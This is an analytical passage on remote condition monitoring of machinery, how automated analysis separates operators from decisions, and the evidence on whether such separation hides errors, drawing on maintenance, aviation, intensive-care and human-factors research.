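# Remote monitoring, the separation of operators from automated decisions, and undetected out-of-context errors

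## How analysis moved away from the operator, and why this may hide errors

Remote monitoring means collecting data about a machine in one place and analysing it in another. Airlines, power companies and mining companies use it. Sensors on the equipment record temperature, pressure or vibration, and a data link carries the readings to a distant centre. People or software there work out the equipment's condition and what to do about it.

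Automated decision systems, software that turns data into a diagnosis, a recommendation or an action, now do much of the analysis. Some follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, while others are models that have learned from past data. The difference matters less than one might expect, and several accidents that writers cite as warnings about artificial intelligence involved only fixed rules.

The operator is the person who runs the equipment and bears the immediate consequences of a wrong decision about it, such as the engineer in a ship's engine room. When the analysis took place beside the machine, the engineer did it or could watch someone else do it. When it takes place a thousand miles away, the engineer may receive only the answer. *The future of condition based monitoring* (Oldfield, McMonies and Haig, 2022) raised the concern that this answer could be wrong for the actual circumstances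 without the operator ever finding out.

### One gearbox, from sensor to repair order

A ship's gearbox sits between the engine and the propeller shaft and reduces the engine's speed to one the propeller can use. As its teeth and bearings wear, the gearbox vibrates differently. An accelerometer, a small sensor on the casing, records the vibration as a long series of numbers.

The raw numbers are hard to interpret, so the next step is to extract features from them, such as the strength of the vibration at each frequency. If a wheel turns 120 times a minute, a chipped tooth on it knocks twice a second, so the damage adds energy at a frequency that an analyst can calculate in advance. The features lead to a diagnosis (healthy, worn bearing, cracked tooth). The diagnosis and its trend over time lead to an estimate of remaining useful life, which is how long the part will keep working. The final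 step is a maintenance order that names the part and the date.

| Step | With analysis on board | With analysis at a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration measurement | Sensor on the gearbox, or an engineer with a portable instrument | Sensor on the gearbox |
| Feature extraction | Engineer, with an analyser | Software, on the ship or at the centre |
| Diagnosis | Engineer, who also listens, feels the casing and looks at the oil | Model at the centre, perhaps with an analyst to review it |
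| Remaining useful life | Engineer's judgement from the trend and the running hours | Model at the centre |
| Maintenance order | Chief engineer | Centre, or its software |
| Repair | Crew or shipyard | Crew or shipyard |

Few real arrangements match either column exactly, but the right-hand one roughly describes what some industries have wanted. Power's *Automated Predictive Monitoring and Diagnosis in the Energy and Natural Resources Sector* (2018) describes the same chain for mines and energy plants. Power works for a technology company and advocates the approach. In her scheme, the plant's existing sensors feed a central facility, where algorithms run continuously to detect early signs of a failure, diagnose it, estimate the equipment's remaining life and recommend a response. The output can then go straight into the maintenance scheduling software, which cuts out many of the manual steps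 in planning work and ordering parts.

Analysis moved partly for commercial reasons. Manufacturers such as Boeing, Rolls-Royce and General Electric set up monitoring centres so they could sell maintenance contracts as well as machines. There are good engineering reasons too. A manufacturer knows its own turbines well, and a centre that monitors a whole fleet can compare one machine with others of the same type. In remote Australian mines, where staff turnover is high, a fault that stops the plant may have started developing before the current manager arrived a few years earlier.

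Power acknowledges that centralisation often comes with fewer people on site and the loss of knowledge that is critical for running and maintaining the equipment. Owners also hesitate to share operating data because the manufacturer might use it to void a warranty, and manufacturers keep data from rival service firms. In her scheme, operators on site no longer do the analysis, but they can still see the results and use them in their own troubleshooting.

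### Condition-based monitoring and the P-F interval

The simplest way to maintain a gearbox is to change each bearing after a fixed number of hours, whatever its condition. This discards good bearings and misses the ones that wear early. With condition-based monitoring, the crew repairs a part only when measurements give evidence of coming failure. The method is a core part of reliability-centred maintenance, the practice of choosing a maintenance strategy for each machine according to how it fails. This practice spread after studies of American aircraft maintenance in the 1960s and 1970s.

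It does not work for everything. Oldfield and colleagues give three conditions, which they take from a 2002 study of maritime maintenance by Mokashi, Wang and Vermar:

- Engineers can define a clear warning state, a measurable condition that shows that failure is on its way.
- The P-F interval is fairly consistent. This is the time between the point at which deterioration can first be detected (P, for potential failure) and the point at which the part stops doing its job (F, for functional failure).
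- Someone or something inspects the part more often than once per P-F interval.

Suppose that a gearbox bearing has a P-F interval of 60 days and the crew checks it every 20 days. In the worst case, the damage becomes detectable just after a check, and the crew finds it 20 days later, 40 days before the bearing fails. That gives the operator comfortably enough time to order a part and plan a port call. The guaranteed notice is the P-F interval minus the time between checks.

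If the ship runs under heavy load and the interval shrinks to 15 days, checking every 20 days as before no longer guarantees the crew any notice. Damage that becomes detectable one day after a check, for example, causes failure on day 16, four days before the next check. If the damage is equally likely to become detectable at any moment between two checks, the gearbox fails before the next check in a quarter of cases (5 days out of 20). In the remaining cases, the crew gets at most 15 days' notice, and about a week on average.

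Continuous sensing solves the problem of the gap between checks. A sensor that reports every minute gives almost the whole interval as warning, whether that is 60 days or 15. But it also produces far more data than a crew can read, and all of it has to be analysed. This is one reason the analysis moves towards software and towards a centre that can serve many ships at once.

Continuous sensing does not solve the problem of an inconsistent interval between the start of damage and failure. Suppose the software at the centre assumes an interval of 60 days and detects damage to a bearing five days after it begins. The software estimates that the bearing has 55 days left, but under heavy load it has only ten. The centre orders a replacement at the port call in a month's time, and the bearing fails at sea. The sensor reading, diagnosis and subtraction were all correct, but the order was wrong because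 the software did not account for the heavy load on that voyage.

This is an out-of-context error, a decision that would be right in the conditions the system was built for but is wrong in the actual ones, even though no part has malfunctioned. Context here means all the facts that determine whether a decision is right, including those that no sensor measures. The engineer on board knows that the ship has been running hard, but she may not know that the estimate doesn't account for it.

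The maintenance literature that Oldfield and colleagues review gives further reasons for caution. Condition-based maintenance is of little use where single shocks do most of the damage, because there is no gradual decline to detect. A 2013 study suggested that even a small measurement error may make it no better than a fixed schedule. False alarms also do harm, because they lead people to open up healthy machinery, which they sometimes reassemble badly.

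### What automation leaves for people to do

Engineers began taking orders from distant centres fairly recently, long after people began overseeing machines that did the work. In the 1960s the American engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan wrote about supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals, a computer close to the machine handles moment-to-moment control, and the person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. They had in mind remote manipulators, mechanical arms so far away that signal delay made continuous steering impractical. Supervisory control depends on the person being able to tell when to step in and still knowing how to do so.

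In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge challenged this assumption in "Ironies of Automation". Strauch's 2017 tribute, which borrows her title, sets out the argument and its influence. Strauch had retired from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, and had good reason to think Bainbridge's paper still mattered.

Designers automate a task because people make mistakes at it. But designers cannot foresee or automate everything, so a person still has to handle the rest. That person must monitor the system and take over when necessary, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

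Research had shown that the quality of visual monitoring falls after about 30 minutes, so nobody can monitor a reliable machine effectively all day. An alarm can do this instead, but then someone has to monitor the alarm in case it fails. Bainbridge identified a more basic problem, writing that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because if a computer makes the decisions on the grounds that human judgement is not good enough, a human has no clear standard for judging them.

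Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without use and "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one". Operators are also called on at the worst moment, when the automation has met something it can't handle, and they have had no recent reason to think about the state of the plant. Bainbridge added that a job that is both boring and responsible is one of the worst kinds for motivation.

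She based her paper's argument on psychology and on what people knew of process plants. For experimental support, Strauch points to Wickens and Kessel, who found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. We can't tell from this result what happens when the person monitoring is also far away.

Bainbridge's remedies included better alarms and displays, but she warned that alarms bring problems of their own, and they have. Adding an alarm to a computer-based control system costs almost nothing, and Power reports that the number and frequency of alarms in processing plants have risen over thirty years. Bainbridge also wanted operators to take manual control from time to time, or at least to practise in a simulator, though instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.

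Bainbridge's operator both watches the machine and takes over from it. Remote monitoring separates these tasks. Staff and software at the centre watch the gearbox, but the engineer on board still has to take over. The person who must act when the analysis fails is therefore no longer the one best placed to notice the failure.

### The argument about distance

Oldfield and colleagues come to the subject from the Royal Navy's nuclear submarines. These vessels are few, expensive and cramped, with little room for spare systems, and their crews are so familiar with them that they know the "feel" of the boat. The central argument takes up only a few sentences of the paper, in a passage about neural networks for gearboxes. Together with what they write later about explanation, it comes to this:

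1. When analysis and monitoring are remote, the operator is detached from the technology that performs them.
2. A detached operator can neither monitor the system nor override its decisions (that is, stop, reverse or replace them before they cause harm).
3. A model can produce a wrong decision when the context changes.
4. So wrong decisions may occur without the operator's knowledge.
5. If the model offers no explanation, things are worse, because the operator may be unable to challenge a decision even where there is reason to.

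The overloaded bearing is enough to support the claim that "the operator may not know that this has happened", because the claim is only about what is possible. The example does not show how often such errors occur, or whether they occur more often with remote analysis than with an engineer using a stethoscope.

The claim about changing context is the easiest to accept, and even enthusiastic supporters of central monitoring agree with it. Power writes that training a model on normal operation is fairly simple, but covering start-ups, shutdowns, shifting loads and changing weather is much harder. Many failures happen during start-ups and shutdowns. She adds that the training data can include faulty readings from failed sensors.

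The claim that a detached operator cannot monitor or override automated decisions is much more doubtful, and too strong without qualification. Power describes a diagnostic system called AHEAD, which monitored a uranium extraction circuit from a central control room at a minerals plant. Control-room operators could see the full reasoning behind each diagnosis, and they could record their agreement or improve on the recommended action. A ship's engineer can also still check a machine by putting a hand on its casing. Distance seems to do harm when combined with other changes, such as a smaller crew or a supplier who sends conclusions but keeps the data. AHEAD partly fits this pattern, because it removed the need for an experienced operator and a metallurgist to watch the circuit themselves, and it is hard to see how their successors would learn enough to correct it.

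The inference also has a gap. Even if the operator cannot check the decision, someone else might. An analyst at the centre may notice that this gearbox is behaving unlike all the others of its type, which an engineer with one gearbox could never notice. The conclusion follows only if nobody else catches the error, or if whoever does catch it fails to tell the ship in time, and Oldfield and colleagues do not argue for this.

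The argument that separating operators from decisions hides errors is far more persuasive when the centre misses a needed repair than when it orders a needless one. If it orders the replacement of a healthy bearing, the crew will open the gearbox and may well see that the bearing was fine. The mistake wastes a day and a new part. If the centre fails to order the replacement of a bad bearing, the engineer has no order to question.

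Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that separation is sometimes worthwhile. Wind turbines are numerous and often far out at sea, and keeping people away from them is safer. If one stops, the others carry on, so it may be worth accepting some errors in exchange for better maintenance across the fleet. A submarine has no such backup, and a wrong decision about its machinery affects everyone on board.

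The paper bases its argument on a literature review and contains no experiment or original data. Its main technical example is a 2017 study by Jing and colleagues, who trained a neural network to diagnose gearbox faults from vibration and compared it with three other kinds of model, all on a gearbox isolated from the larger machinery around it. The naval material draws on experience; McMonies gives the Royal Navy as his affiliation. It reports that the Vanguard-class submarines were running past their original design life and having more sudden failures, which is a problem for a method that needs a long and steady P-F interval. But the paper describes no incident in which remote analysis misled a crew. Its accidents are the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the loss of Air France 447, which involved conventional automation aboard the aircraft, not machine learning or a remote centre. The authors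 concede that errors in control are generally more acute than errors in maintenance, but maintain that the weak point in both is the link between engineer and machine. That may be true, but it is an analogy and needs support from cases closer to ship maintenance.

### The two works behind the key step

In the critical passage, Oldfield and colleagues cite one work for the operator's detachment and another for the unnoticed errors. A reader would expect to find the missing evidence in those works.

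The source cited for the detachment of analysis from the operator is *Engineering the smarts* (Borth and Hendriks, 2016), a five-page paper from a systems engineering conference in Norway. Its subtitle, "An illustration of the disconnect between control engineering and AI", refers to a gap between two branches of engineering. This does not establish a gap between the person who runs a machine and the analysis of its data, which the argument requires.

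*Probabilistic System Summaries for Behavior Architecting* (Borth, 2014), an earlier paper from the same line of work, bears indirectly on the question. It compares two designs for an automated building. In one, each room controls its own heating, cooling and lighting. In the other, a central system collects data from all the rooms and sets a strategy for the building. The choice affects cost, privacy, robustness and which data are available for a decision. If the central system can save enough energy by cutting services in empty rooms, it can keep the occupied ones comfortable, and no single room has the information to work that out. But if someone masks the occupancy data for privacy, the central system has to decide on incomplete information. Borth reasonably concludes that no design is best for every building. The paper addresses where decisions should be made, but not the problem of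 an operator missing a wrong one.

For unnoticed errors, Oldfield and colleagues cite *Managing AI*, a call for papers from the information systems journal MIS Quarterly. The 2019 document invites submissions to a special issue and consists of a motivation, a list of topics, some criteria and a timetable. The most relevant topics it suggests are the management of intended and unintended outcomes of AI, and the evaluation and monitoring of AI in organisations. It reports no findings and does not mention remote operators or errors that escape them. Oldfield and colleagues label it as a call for papers in their own reference list. They cite it rather than *Special Issue Editor’s Comments* (Berente, Gu and colleagues, 2021), the introduction that the same four editors wrote for the published issue.

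The source the paper cites gives no evidence that detaching operators from decisions leads to unnoticed errors. The claim may still be true, and Bainbridge's reasoning gives some grounds for believing it. To learn whether operators miss such errors, and how often, we need accident investigations and experiments on operators.

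## What separates an operator from a decision

Oldfield and colleagues describe a detached operator, but their examples involve several different losses. The remote centre moves the analysis off the ship, the unexplained model gives no reasons for its outputs, and the 737 MAX pilots cannot overrule the software. Evidence about one of these losses may have little bearing on the others, so we should distinguish them first.

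Distance, missing information, lack of time or lack of authority can separate an operator from a decision about her equipment.

### Four ways to lose the link

Each loss can occur alone, as the example of the ship's engineer and her gearbox shows. Suppose the analysis moves to a centre ashore, but the centre sends her every reading and the reasoning behind each order. She has a week to think about an order, and she may refuse it. Only distance separates her from the decision, so she can't watch the analysts at work, but she can do almost everything else she could before.

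If the computer is in a cabinet next to the gearbox but displays only "replace bearing", the operator still has her week and her right to refuse, but no grounds for refusing. If it shows all its reasoning and has a working stop button, but shuts the gearbox down half a second after it detects a fault, she lacks only time. If she has the data, the reasons and the week, but the maintenance contract lets only the supplier change an order, she may have to carry out an order she knows is wrong.

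Distance does harm mostly by bringing on the other three: a data link carries only what somebody chose to send, and messages take time.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a similar list of four conditions that a person overseeing a system must meet to reduce its risks. She needs causal power (some action of hers would avert the harm), epistemic access (she knows enough to choose that action), self-control (she can decide on it and follow through) and fitting intentions (she wants to). Causal power corresponds to authority and epistemic access to information. Distance is not on their list, which supports treating it as a cause of problems more than a problem in itself. Fitting intentions rightly have no counterpart among the four kinds of separation, because an engineer who doesn't care enough to read an order has not been separated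 from it.

Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace where people ignore the overseer by default. An engineer whose refusals never change anything has no real authority, even if the manual grants it.

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, give two figures for how much time a person needs to respond. The higher, ten minutes, comes from an industrial alarm guideline, which assumes that a person can handle six urgent alarms an hour. The lower, two minutes, is how long the very experienced pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 took to decide what to do after the plane hit a flock of birds and lost engine power, before they landed on the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park treat that as an exceptional minimum. One guideline and one excellent crew make only a rough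 standard, but the half-second shutdown leaves far less time than even the lower figure.

An operator who loses the power to change a decision may also lose their understanding of it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. Feeling less knowledgeable is not the same as knowing less, but an engineer who can't change an order may well stop trying to understand it.

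### Remote control and full autonomy

An operator can work remotely without being separated from the decisions. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes vessels that Haagensen's company, Ocean Infinity, runs with no crew aboard. Staff in a control centre ashore watch several vessels at once and intervene when they need to. Haagensen writes that control is "redistributed, not removed". That seems fair, because the person ashore makes the decisions. She would become separated from them if she had so many vessels to watch that the software on one of them routinely acted before she could look at it.

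With full autonomy, nobody is expected to check the decision. A programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that runs much of a chemical plant, closes a valve on a reactor without human approval. The designers knew that nobody would be checking, so they had to make the valve safe without a human check.

Separation falls between these two arrangements. An organisation still relies on someone to catch wrong decisions, but that person no longer has the means to do so.

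### Four hard cases

A pilot can sit within reach of every control and still be as badly separated from a decision as anyone in this report, if nobody has told her about the software making it. Crews of the Boeing 737 MAX were in this position before the first crash. They hadn't been told about software that could move the aircraft's nose, and that software was conventional, with no machine learning. Even a switch that would stop the software is little help to a pilot who doesn't know the software is there.

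A distant engineer can also see more than the people beside the machine. EPRI Journal's *Getting the Right Information to the Right Person at the Right Time* (2018), from the American electricity industry's research institute, describes a case at Duke Energy, a large utility. Software at a monitoring centre picked up a jump in the vibration of a rebuilt steam turbine that was too slight for the plant's operators to see. The vibration jumped again a month later. The centre's staff and the operators took the turbine offline and found that it was throwing off pieces of its blades. A Duke manager said that replacing it could have cost up to $35 million.

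Without the centre, nobody would have made a decision, so it would be odd to say that it separated these operators from one. The centre told them what it had seen, and together they worked out what to do. If it had sent a shutdown order without explanation, the operators would have lacked both information and authority.

In the next case, the model runs on a computer inside the plant, but only the supplier's cloud service can change its settings. Steve Yates discusses such arrangements in *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), written for the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. A logic controller stores its rules and safety limits on site, and a network connection lets others monitor it but not control it. Yates argues that newer AI systems have reversed this by keeping the rules, the logs and the power to update the model in the cloud. An engineer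 who finds the model wrong for today's conditions then has no authority to change it, even though she is in the plant, and when the connection drops she can't request a change. A service that promises 99.9% availability may still be down for almost nine hours a year.

In his main example, from 2023, the driverless trucks at the Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Queensland lost contact with their central system. An excavator operator rested his bucket on the ground and got out. While he was returning to the cab, the connection came back, and a truck started moving and reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. Yates asks what authority governed the restart. Evidently it was not the excavator operator, who was the nearest person. Yates presents the incident as a lesson about AI, but nothing in his account depends on a model that learned from data.

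The last case is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, which runs on a vendor's servers and pays a company's bills. The clerk in charge of payments may be far from the servers, but being near them would not help her. Her separation from the agent's decisions depends on whether she can see which invoice it matched to which order, whether it waits for her approval before paying, and whether she can stop or reverse a payment. The vendor may also replace the model overnight, changing the agent's decisions without changing how her screen looks. The definition covers this case as long as it gives distance no special weight.

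### The trouble with "human in the loop"

The usual remedy for these losses is to promise a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase obscures what the human does, and begins with its origin in control engineering.

In Sheridan's diagrams of supervisory control, a sensor sends data to a controller, the controller sends commands to an actuator such as a motor, and the sensor then sends data on what the motor has changed. If the circuit also includes a person who can watch and reprogram the controller, she is literally in a loop, because information comes to her from the machine and her instructions go back to it.

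Wilson and colleagues argue that systems that make decisions about loans, benefits or patients have no such return path. These systems take data from many places, and nobody routinely expects the result to return to each one, so a person who reviews the result is not in a loop.

The phrase "in the loop" can also mean either having control or being kept informed. A manager whose staff "keep her in the loop" receives news, and usually nobody expects her to act on it, whereas a person in a control loop routinely acts. A vendor can promise a human in the loop, let the buyer assume that this person has control, and supply someone who only receives information. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, after greenwashing.

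Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen made a related complaint about "on the loop" in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021). They wrote that engineers used "human in the loop" for a person who could halt the system, and that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further from the system. They point to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 warning of nuclear attack to be false. He had 30 minutes, whereas many automated systems act within milliseconds.

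The claim about the missing return path is too broad. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) identifies five routes by which an automated decision can affect later ones, and finds examples of all five in published research. Several of these examples come from lending. A lender finds out who repays only from the people it lent to, so every refusal affects the data used to build its next model. If it charges a borrower it rates as risky more, it makes default more likely, and the default then seems to confirm the rating. Wilson and colleagues could correctly reply that none of these loops includes an overseer, so their conclusion stands even though the premise is false.

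Maintenance fits the engineers' picture far better than lending does. The sensor on the gearbox detects a vibration, the centre orders a new bearing, the crew fits it, and the same sensor measures the result. The loop is complete and includes the engineer, but like a motor, she only carries out the instruction. Being in the loop gives her no say in it. I think that is a stronger objection to the phrase than the missing return path.

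Wilson and colleagues allow for real loops in which people correct a model as it learns, but they hold that such systems are nowhere near use in settings with serious consequences. Duke Energy looks like a counterexample, because its experts review the software's alarms and retrain it. When the extreme cold of a polar vortex set off many alarms, they retrained the software to accept equipment temperatures that low.

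The best part of *Humanwashing* is its practical advice that researchers should ask where people are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. These questions cover distance, information, time and authority, and each has a checkable answer.

### What distance buys

Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, adding the people lowered performance. This weakens the assumption that keeping an operator involved makes decisions safer, and there are other reasons to separate operators from decisions.

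The plainest reason for operating remotely is safety. Uncrewed vessels expose nobody to heavy seas and can work where sending a crew would be unsafe. Haagensen, whose company sells remote operation, admits that people can't always step in physically, so engineers must plan in advance how a system will recover.

Distance also lets a few experts serve many sites. In 2007 the American utility Exelon began a pilot in which two people at headquarters monitored 17 nuclear units. According to Power Magazine's *Catching Faults with Centralized Condition Monitoring*, decentralised monitoring would have required over 300 part-time staff and seven person-years of work annually. One incident shows the value of monitoring a whole fleet. Most of Exelon's plants had restricted the movement of a certain cooling valve so that it could not trip a turbine. Peach Bottom's staff planned to do the same but had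 not yet done so, and the software detected a small change in vibration there that no ordinary alarm had registered.

The article, contributed by a communications firm, credits the pilot with $540,000 in avoided costs over two months. Exelon calculated the savings by multiplying the cost of each possible failure by its estimated probability. For example, a seizing pump coupling would have cost $700,000 to fix and had a 70% chance of failing, so it counted as $490,000. The itemised savings add up to $550,000, not $540,000, and this one estimate makes up almost nine-tenths of the total. Nobody compared the monitored units with unmonitored ones.

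Duke's figures are larger but have the same weakness. Its centres made over 400 "catches" in 2017. About 1% of alarms led staff to open a case, and 70% of cases required action, so a thousand alarms yielded roughly seven useful warnings. In one catch, a large outdoor motor was running warm, and the centre asked the plant to check an air filter that was not due for replacement for months. Dust from a construction road had clogged it. These are real benefits, but a count of catches leaves out problems the centres missed and warnings that failed to prevent losses. An insurer told EPRI Journal of incidents in which a centre noticed a problem, but poor communication or a slow response at the plant let losses reach tens of millions of dollars.

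### The test in intensive care

Hospitals offer better evidence because they record deaths and researchers have run randomised trials there. In remote intensive care, off-site specialists review patients' data and talk by video with the bedside team. People do most of the analysis, so the results are more relevant to distance and authority than to automation.

*Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with about 2.16 million patients. Eighteen of them compared patients before and after a remote service began, so other improvements over the same period could explain any apparent benefit. Six non-randomised studies gave usable adjusted figures for deaths in intensive care. Three found lower death rates with remote care, including one of 118,990 patients where the rate was 26% lower, and three found no clear difference.

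None of the three randomised trials found fewer deaths under remote care. In one, patients under remote care died more than twice as often, but hospitals had chosen sicker patients for remote care, and the difference was no longer clear after adjustment for severity. Pscheidl and colleagues rated the evidence on deaths as very uncertain throughout.

The largest trial, TELESCOPE, took place in 30 Brazilian public hospital units between 2019 and 2021. ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024) explains that half the units continued their usual care and half added daily video rounds with a remote specialist. Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 15,230 patients. The average stay was 8.1 days with remote rounds and 7.1 days without, and the share of patients who died in hospital was 41.6% with remote rounds and 40.2% without. Neither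 difference was statistically significant after adjustment. The local teams accepted 74% of the specialists' recommendations. But the specialists could only advise, they held rounds only on weekdays, and most of the trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay* (Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 studies with 477,637 patients. The risk of death in intensive care was 18% lower than under standard care when the remote team could make decisions, but there was no advantage when it could only advise. This result counts against concerns about separation, since patients did best where the bedside team had given up some authority.

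Comparisons between hospitals are weaker evidence than they look, because hospitals that give remote doctors more authority may differ from the rest in other ways. *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* describes one programme in which remote doctors fully managed about half the patients and could act for the others only in emergencies or under agreed protocols. Results were similar in both groups, though the article does not give the figures. In *Managed Critical Care*, more remote intervention was associated with higher odds of death, probably because sicker patients needed more of it.

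In trials, remote specialists working with a full bedside team have shown neither a reliable benefit nor clear harm. The studies provide little evidence about undetected errors, because their statistics don't distinguish a wrong recommendation that a nurse quietly corrected from one that nobody noticed, unless the patient died.

### Wind turbines and submarines

Unlike a hospital patient, a wind turbine has no staff nearby. Siemens Gamesa (2020), a manufacturer, reported that its remote centres monitored and operated more than 25,000 turbines and could solve about 85% of failures without sending a technician. The company did not say how it calculated the 85% figure, and some of those solutions were presumably just alarm resets.

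Oldfield and colleagues accept some errors here only if the owner can calculate that maintenance has improved. For example, a wind farm of 100 turbines might have five out of action on an average day under local maintenance. A remote centre might miss some faults that a visiting technician would have caught, but catch more faults early, so that the average falls to four. That average already includes the effects of the centre's mistakes, so the owner is better off, and there is normally nobody inside a turbine when it stops. With 100 turbines, the owner can also find out fairly soon whether the average fell.

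The same improvement would not settle the matter for a nuclear submarine, where one missed fault can endanger the whole crew. A navy also has so few submarines that it might wait decades for enough failures to tell whether the new method was better. The model's task is also harder, because a submarine gearbox's vibration depends on the rest of the drive train, the oil, and the temperature and humidity of the compartment. In an emergency, the engineers may have to put the safety of the boat ahead of the safety of its reactor, and a model trained on gearbox vibration cannot make that judgement.

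The argument for turbines assumes that errors affect them one at a time. A centre that runs the same software on thousands of machines can be wrong about many of them at once, as Duke's software was during the polar vortex. That error produced so many false alarms that the staff could hardly overlook it. If the software had instead treated a common fault as normal, having many turbines would have provided much less protection.

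The argument against submarines has little to do with distance. A submarine on patrol avoids transmitting, so a model that advised its engineers would probably have to run on board. The engineers could stand next to it and still have no way to tell why it recommended replacing a bearing, or to reject the recommendation.

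## Monitoring from a distance

Monitoring a decision means being able to notice that it is wrong, so a submarine engineer could watch the model beside her all day without monitoring it. Oldfield and colleagues believe a detached operator loses the ability to notice wrong decisions.

### What it takes to notice an error

Suppose the accelerometer on the ship's gearbox works loose and measures less vibration than there is. The software ashore diagnoses a healthy bearing. A careful analyst at the centre opens the graph behind the diagnosis, sees low vibration and agrees. He has checked the software's reasoning, but he cannot catch the error because his data came from the same loose sensor. The engineer on board can notice it by putting her hand on the casing and feeling it shake.

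A monitor therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the system she is checking. She also has to be paying attention when the evidence appears and know enough to interpret it. A new recruit who feels the casing shake may assume that all gearboxes do that.

Researchers who study operators usually measure something broader, situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer has it if she knows that the vibration is rising, that this points to a worn bearing, and that the bearing probably won't last until port. The analyst ashore may know the first two but get the third wrong, because nobody has told him that the captain plans to run at full power to stay ahead of a storm.

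Situation awareness helps operators monitor automated systems, but an operator with good situation awareness can still miss a wrong decision. For example, she may know the exact state of a gearbox but not what the software has decided about it.

### What a remote feed leaves out and what it adds

An engineer in an engine room notices many things that the installed sensors don't measure. She can hear a change in pitch, smell hot oil, feel vibration and look over at the next pump. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis on uncrewed ships, Lynch expects remote operators to depend more heavily on their technical systems because they lack such physical cues.

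Microphones and more cameras could restore some of these cues, but somebody has to choose what to send. In *The Remote Support Centre*, Klang, Lindkvist and colleagues worked with three Swedish companies that run passenger boats and found that one of the main technical problems was selecting among the thousands of signals a vessel can transmit. Designers make that selection before they know what will go wrong, so they will tend to pick the signals that reveal the faults they already have in mind.

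People who work side by side also pass on information without meaning to. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025), a concept paper with no experiment, describes "implicit coordination", in which team members anticipate one another's needs without speaking. It argues that this is harder to keep up when people communicate through screens and at different times. A ship's engineer may overhear at breakfast that the vessel touched a sandbank in the night, while the analyst ashore learns of it only if someone thinks to tell him.

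Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson staged an exercise on an uncrewed river ferry, with a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and then a lost connection to the shore. Professional rescue services took part, and people played the passengers and the remote operator. The exercise exposed problems with situation awareness, communication and physical access to the ferry.

A monitoring centre, however, has months of records, readings from sister machines and software that can separate frequencies the ear cannot, so it can spot what people at the plant miss, as Duke Energy's did. Designers can also add cues that nobody on board would have. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), eighteen people at Cranfield University monitored simulated cars and drones while wearing a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was.

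Staff at the monitoring centre may well know more than the ship's engineer about faults that the designers expected. But the engineer has the advantage with unexpected faults, which are also the most likely to mislead the software.

### Attention and steady automation

Good evidence does not help someone who has stopped looking at it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

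For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, while for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. Parasuraman and his co-authors called this complacency. It apparently came from the routine's consistency, since the constant group included people whose routine always had a low detection rate.

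The experiment used conventional automation rather than machine learning, but it is unusually similar to the gearbox case. The routine failed to report a fault, just as a centre may fail to order a repair.

It also reports better news for remote centres: people who had nothing to do except monitor detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine was steady or variable. An analyst whose whole job is to watch one machine resembles these people. A ship's engineer who has an engine room to run, and who assumes all is well when the centre is silent, looks much more like the complacent group.

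Half an hour is much shorter than a working shift, however, so Bainbridge's doubts about all-day monitoring still apply. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots, adds that operators tend to put too much trust in a system that fails once in ten million hours, because they underestimate the chance that it will fail.

Inattention may not be the whole explanation. In *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. When the program failed, people took longer to make decisions, and these delays were associated with low situation awareness. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much situation awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely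 cause was the shift from working something out to merely receiving the answer. If so, telling operators to concentrate harder will not help much, because an engineer who used to diagnose her own gearbox knew its condition partly from doing the diagnosis.

### Eighteen experiments and a nuclear simulator

Psychologists call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder: the more a system does for people, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), defend the idea on the strength of a meta-analysis that three of them had published in 2014. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

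The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and by how people performed, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher result, and −1 means that every increase went with a lower one.

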